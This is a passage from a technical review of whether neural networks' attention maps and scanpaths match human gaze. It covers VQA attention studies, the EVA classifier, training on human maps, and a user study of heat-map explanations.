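| SAN | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| HieCoAtt, whole question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Task-independent saliency | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| A bright spot in the centre | 0.458 | – |
| Another person | 0.623 | – |

The saliency model's maps matched where people looked almost twice as well as the maps from the networks that had to answer the question, even though the saliency model never received it. A bias toward the center of the image may explain this, because the artificial map with a central spot also matched people's maps better than both networks did, and its correlation with the saliency maps was 0.877.

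For the last column, Das and colleagues removed every human map that correlated positively with the central spot. HieCoAtt then scored higher than the saliency model, which had previously been ahead. This correction is harsh because it keeps only the cases where people avoided the centre, and any map that favours the centre must do badly on those. Still, HieCoAtt's correlation stayed positive, at 0.114, so its maps contain some information about where a particular question leads people to look. We can't tell how far this falls short of the agreement between people without a figure for that agreement on this smaller set.

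Das and colleagues also suggest that more accurate models agree slightly better with people. SAN was 58.9% accurate and HieCoAtt 62.1%, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

*Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2016) introduced the attention-correctness metric, which measures the share of attention weight inside the named object's box. Like the cosine test of Pandey and colleagues, it relies on human annotations instead of gaze.

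They then trained the network of Xu and colleagues to attend to the boxes, by adding a loss for each word that refers to one:

L_attn = −Σ_i β_i log α_i,

where the β values are equal inside the box, zero outside it, and sum to one. The gradient of this loss with respect to the score of region i is α_i − β_i. If the dog fills cells 10 and 11, each has a β of 0.5. A weight of 0.2 on cell 10 gives a gradient of −0.3, which raises the cell's score. A weight of 0.4 on the telephone box gives +0.4, which lowers its score, even if the network could predict "dog" just as well from that cell. The loss trains the map to look right, whatever the rest of the network does with it.

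The table shows the average attention correctness for phrases in the networks' own captions, grouped by box size. The baseline gives every region the same weight.

| Box | Uniform weights | Trained on captions only | Trained on captions and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.120 | 0.248 | 0.368 |
| Medium | 0.373 | 0.537 | 0.612 |
| Large | 0.736 | 0.812 | 0.826 |

Caption training alone roughly doubled the weight on small objects compared with the baseline, and adding the boxes tripled it. For large objects, even a uniform map puts almost three quarters of its weight in the right place, so a high score on them means little.

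Training on the boxes also raised BLEU-4 on Flickr30k from 20.1 to 21.0. COCO doesn't link words to boxes, so Liu and colleagues matched nouns to labelled objects by similarity of meaning, and BLEU-4 rose from 26.9 to 27.6. They also found that captions with high attention correctness scored better than those with low correctness (28.1 compared with 25.4). But photographs with one large object give high correctness almost automatically, and they may also be easier to describe.

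### EVA

EVA is a hard-attention classifier designed to be accurate while looking at images in a human-like way. It learns only from class labels, not from human gaze data. Each glimpse has a sharp 8 × 8 crop and a coarse view of the surrounding 16 × 16 pixels. Twelve sharp crops can cover 75% of a 32 × 32 photograph, so the model doesn't have to be very selective.

A convolutional network (CNN) processes the sharp crop. Above it are two recurrent layers. The lower one chooses locations and the upper one classifies, which reverses the roles of DRAM's layers. This two-layer design comes from MRAM, an earlier model by the same group. Pan and colleagues add two mechanisms that they describe as inspired by neuroscience, but they don't claim that the mechanisms are biologically accurate.

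One is variance control. RAM samples each location from a bell curve of fixed width, but EVA adjusts the width according to its prediction error. It keeps a short-term and a long-term average of the error, takes the absolute difference u between them, and sets the standard deviation to

σ = σ_min + (σ_max − σ_min) tanh(ku),

where k is a constant. Suppose both averages are 0.5 and the error jumps to 1.5. If the short-term average moves halfway to the new value and the long-term one a tenth of the way, they become 1.0 and 0.6. Then u rises from 0 to 0.4, and the next fixation can land further afield. A sudden improvement widens the search just as a sudden deterioration does, because only the size of the difference counts. During training, the error comes from the correct label. At test time, EVA instead uses the change in its own predictions from one glimpse to the next.

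The other mechanism is a gate between the recurrent layers. When its value is near 1, it blocks the new glimpse and the classifier mostly keeps its previous state, while a value near 0 lets the glimpse through. The gate's value depends on both layers and on σ, so uncertainty affects how EVA uses a glimpse as well as where it looks next.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Gazeformer is trained on human scanpaths to predict them. EVA-Mobile replaces EVA's CNN with a pretrained MobileNetV3. The last four rows show results for EVA with components removed. The figures for the always-centre policy come from the earlier paper by Pan and colleagues.

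| Model | Accuracy | DTW | NSS | GCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | – | 702 | 1.145 | – |
| Gazeformer | – | 669 | 0.757 | 0.068 |
| RAM, sharp crop only | 62.3% | 1,177 | 0.228 | −0.041 |
| DRAM, both crops | 62.2% | 837 | 0.665 | 0.044 |
| MRAM, both crops | 58.2% | 945 | 0.315 | 0.057 |
| Saccader | 77.8% | 928 | 0.277 | −0.001 |
| EVA-Mobile | 76.1% | 825 | 0.786 | 0.080 |
| EVA | 79.8% | 856 | 0.481 | 0.064 |
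| EVA without the CNN | 62.4% | 800 | 0.511 | 0.057 |
| EVA without the gate | 79.0% | 864 | 0.391 | 0.026 |
| EVA without variance control | 75.1% | 894 | 0.386 | 0.032 |
| EVA with the CNN only | 70.0% | 1,020 | 0.264 | −0.023 |

EVA was far more accurate than RAM, the 2014 design, and slightly more accurate than ResNet18, a standard convolutional network that scored 78.0%. Pan and colleagues ran the baselines themselves, with shared optimiser settings and a single random seed. ResNet18 usually exceeds 90% on CIFAR-10 when researchers tune its training, so EVA's lead over it here is poor evidence that a few glimpses work as well as the whole image.

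The gaze scores are also less impressive next to the always-centre policy. No model in the comparison matched the policy's NSS, and only Gazeformer had a better DTW. If Pan and colleagues used the reference values from their earlier paper, EVA's centre-corrected results are −0.08 for DTW, +0.02 for ScanMatch, −0.11 for NSS and +0.09 for AUC. These average about −0.02, so EVA's positive GCS would come entirely from the movement term. But the reference values may have changed between the papers, because MRAM's GCS of 0.057 is higher than the formula allows with the earlier ones.

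A policy that scores as human-like can also be a poor one for the network. Fixating the centre had the most human-like NSS, but when Pan and colleagues forced the trained EVA to do so twelve times, its accuracy fell from 79.8% to 57.6%. With random locations it was 70.5%. Centre fixation presumably did worse because repeating the same glimpse adds no new evidence.

### Does a stronger encoder make scanpaths less human?

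Pan and colleagues argue that better feature extraction reduces a model's need to search, so its scanpaths become less human-like as its accuracy improves. They call this an "alignment tax". Their best evidence is the CNN-only version of EVA, which was almost twelve percentage points more accurate than MRAM with both crops, but GCS fell from 0.057 to −0.023.

Other rows fit the argument less well. Adding either the gate or variance control to the CNN-only version raised both accuracy and GCS. Adding the CNN to a model that already had both mechanisms raised accuracy by 17 points and GCS slightly, but made DTW and NSS a little worse. EVA-Mobile, which has a pretrained encoder, had more human-like scores than EVA on every gaze measure.

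A test on larger photographs gave a similar result. Pan and colleagues trained EVA-Mobile to classify COCO images and compared its scanpaths with those of people searching for a particular object. The model's scanpaths were closer to people's with a pretrained encoder (DTW 280, NSS 0.307) than when it was trained from scratch (DTW 513, NSS −0.074). The model trained from scratch was also ten points less accurate.

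A CNN made MRAM's scanpaths less human in one training run, but stronger encoders don't generally have this effect. Pan and colleagues' earlier experiments with MRAM suggest that accuracy is only loosely related to agreement with people. When they varied the size of the glimpses, the most accurate version reached 65.3% accuracy with a GCS of 0.006. The version with the highest GCS, 0.029, was 58.5% accurate, and its path was less than half as long as a typical human one. FoAViS's jumps, by contrast, were longer than people's.

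### What agreement is evidence of

Human gaze shows where people find evidence, but a network may use evidence from other parts of the image. If a classifier labels an image "dog" because of the paving stones, a faithful map will match human gaze poorly. Low agreement can therefore be a map's most useful result, provided that other tests show the map is faithful.

Even a network without such a defect can look at different regions than people do, because several regions may be enough to answer a question. Das and colleagues note that a region that contains the whole human map is also enough, and that people could probably still answer if random pixels were missing from their map.

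Some recent work nevertheless treats gaze as the standard for explanations. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) use eye-tracking data as "ground truth" for post-hoc maps of image classifiers, and describe the comparison as measuring the maps' fidelity to human gaze. It doesn't measure the maps' fidelity to the classifier. They also show that the choice of measure matters, since for one type of network the maps overlapped almost completely with human gaze by one measure, while their linear correlation with it was close to zero.

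*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) proposes a post-hoc explanation method for large vision-language models and reports a rank correlation with the maps of Das and colleagues more than 46% higher than that of earlier methods. Such an improvement can come from the explanation method alone, even if the model still finds its evidence in the same places.

### Training on human maps

If agreement with people reflected better use of the image, training a network on human maps should improve its answers by improving how it uses the image. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan tested two methods that seemed to do this in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (2020). Both methods adjust the gradients of the answer with respect to the image regions, rather than the attention weights. HINT trains the network to rank regions by gradient in the same order as the human maps of Das and colleagues. SCR uses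 people's written explanations to identify the important regions and penalises the network when other regions influence the correct answer more.

The test set, VQA-CPv2, has a different distribution of answers from its training set. In yes-or-no questions, for example, "no" is the more common answer in training and "yes" in the test. A network that guesses from the question alone therefore does badly. Shrestha and colleagues trained both methods on the relevant regions, on deliberately irrelevant ones and on random ones, and averaged the accuracy over five runs.

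| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, new in every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The human guidance made no detectable difference to accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra loss works by disrupting what the network had learned about common answers. With HINT, accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to 73.9%. Test accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 41.1% to 65.2%, but it hardly changed on questions about numbers or anything else. A much cruder method, which adds a loss that trains the network to score every answer zero on 1% of the data, reached 48.9%.

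The human maps did affect the gradients a little. The gradients' rank correlation with human attention was 0.102 after training HINT on relevant regions, 0.051 after training it on fixed random ones, and 0.011 without HINT. But for 70% of HINT's correct answers, the most influential region was not among the three that people considered most relevant. Shrestha and colleagues call these answers improperly grounded. This label is only right if the network had no good evidence outside those three regions, so the 70% figure partly measures how plausible the network's choice of region looks to people. The comparison between relevant and random regions doesn't depend on that assumption and is the stronger result.

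Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, attribute part of the failure to the data. Training on human maps assumes that the features of the marked region contain the relevant object, but often they don't. Reich and Schultz report that such methods can be much more effective when this is corrected. The results of Shrestha and colleagues may therefore apply to these methods on this test rather than to all training on human maps.

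### Do heat maps help the people who use them?

A plausible map could still be useful if it helped people judge when to rely on a model. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested this with 180 psychology students, randomly divided into nine groups. All the groups studied the predictions of a VGG-16 network that identifies bird species. Five groups also received heat maps, each from a different method. Three received other kinds of explanation, such as how the image would have to change for the network to choose another species, and one received no explanation.

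The students then predicted which images the network would classify correctly. Akula and Zhu defined trust and reliance by the accuracy of these predictions, so blind confidence would not have scored well. The groups with heat maps did not differ significantly from the group without explanations. Two of the three other kinds of explanation did significantly better than the heat maps. Akula and Zhu give no figures for these comparisons, and with about twenty people per group, the study could have missed a modest benefit from the heat maps.

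The students' ratings were clearer. On a scale from 0 to 9, they rated the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1 for usefulness, and the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4.

Despite the paper's title, none of the heat maps showed attention weights. All five methods, including LIME, were post-hoc, and the network had no recurrent attention. The study is therefore indirect evidence about a captioning network's maps, although those maps look similar to the reader. LIME maps had helped students in a study by Ribeiro and colleagues notice that a classifier relied on snow. That classifier had one obvious defect, which a bright patch could reveal. To predict which birds a network will confuse, people need to know what it detected inside the bright patch, and a heat map doesn't show that.
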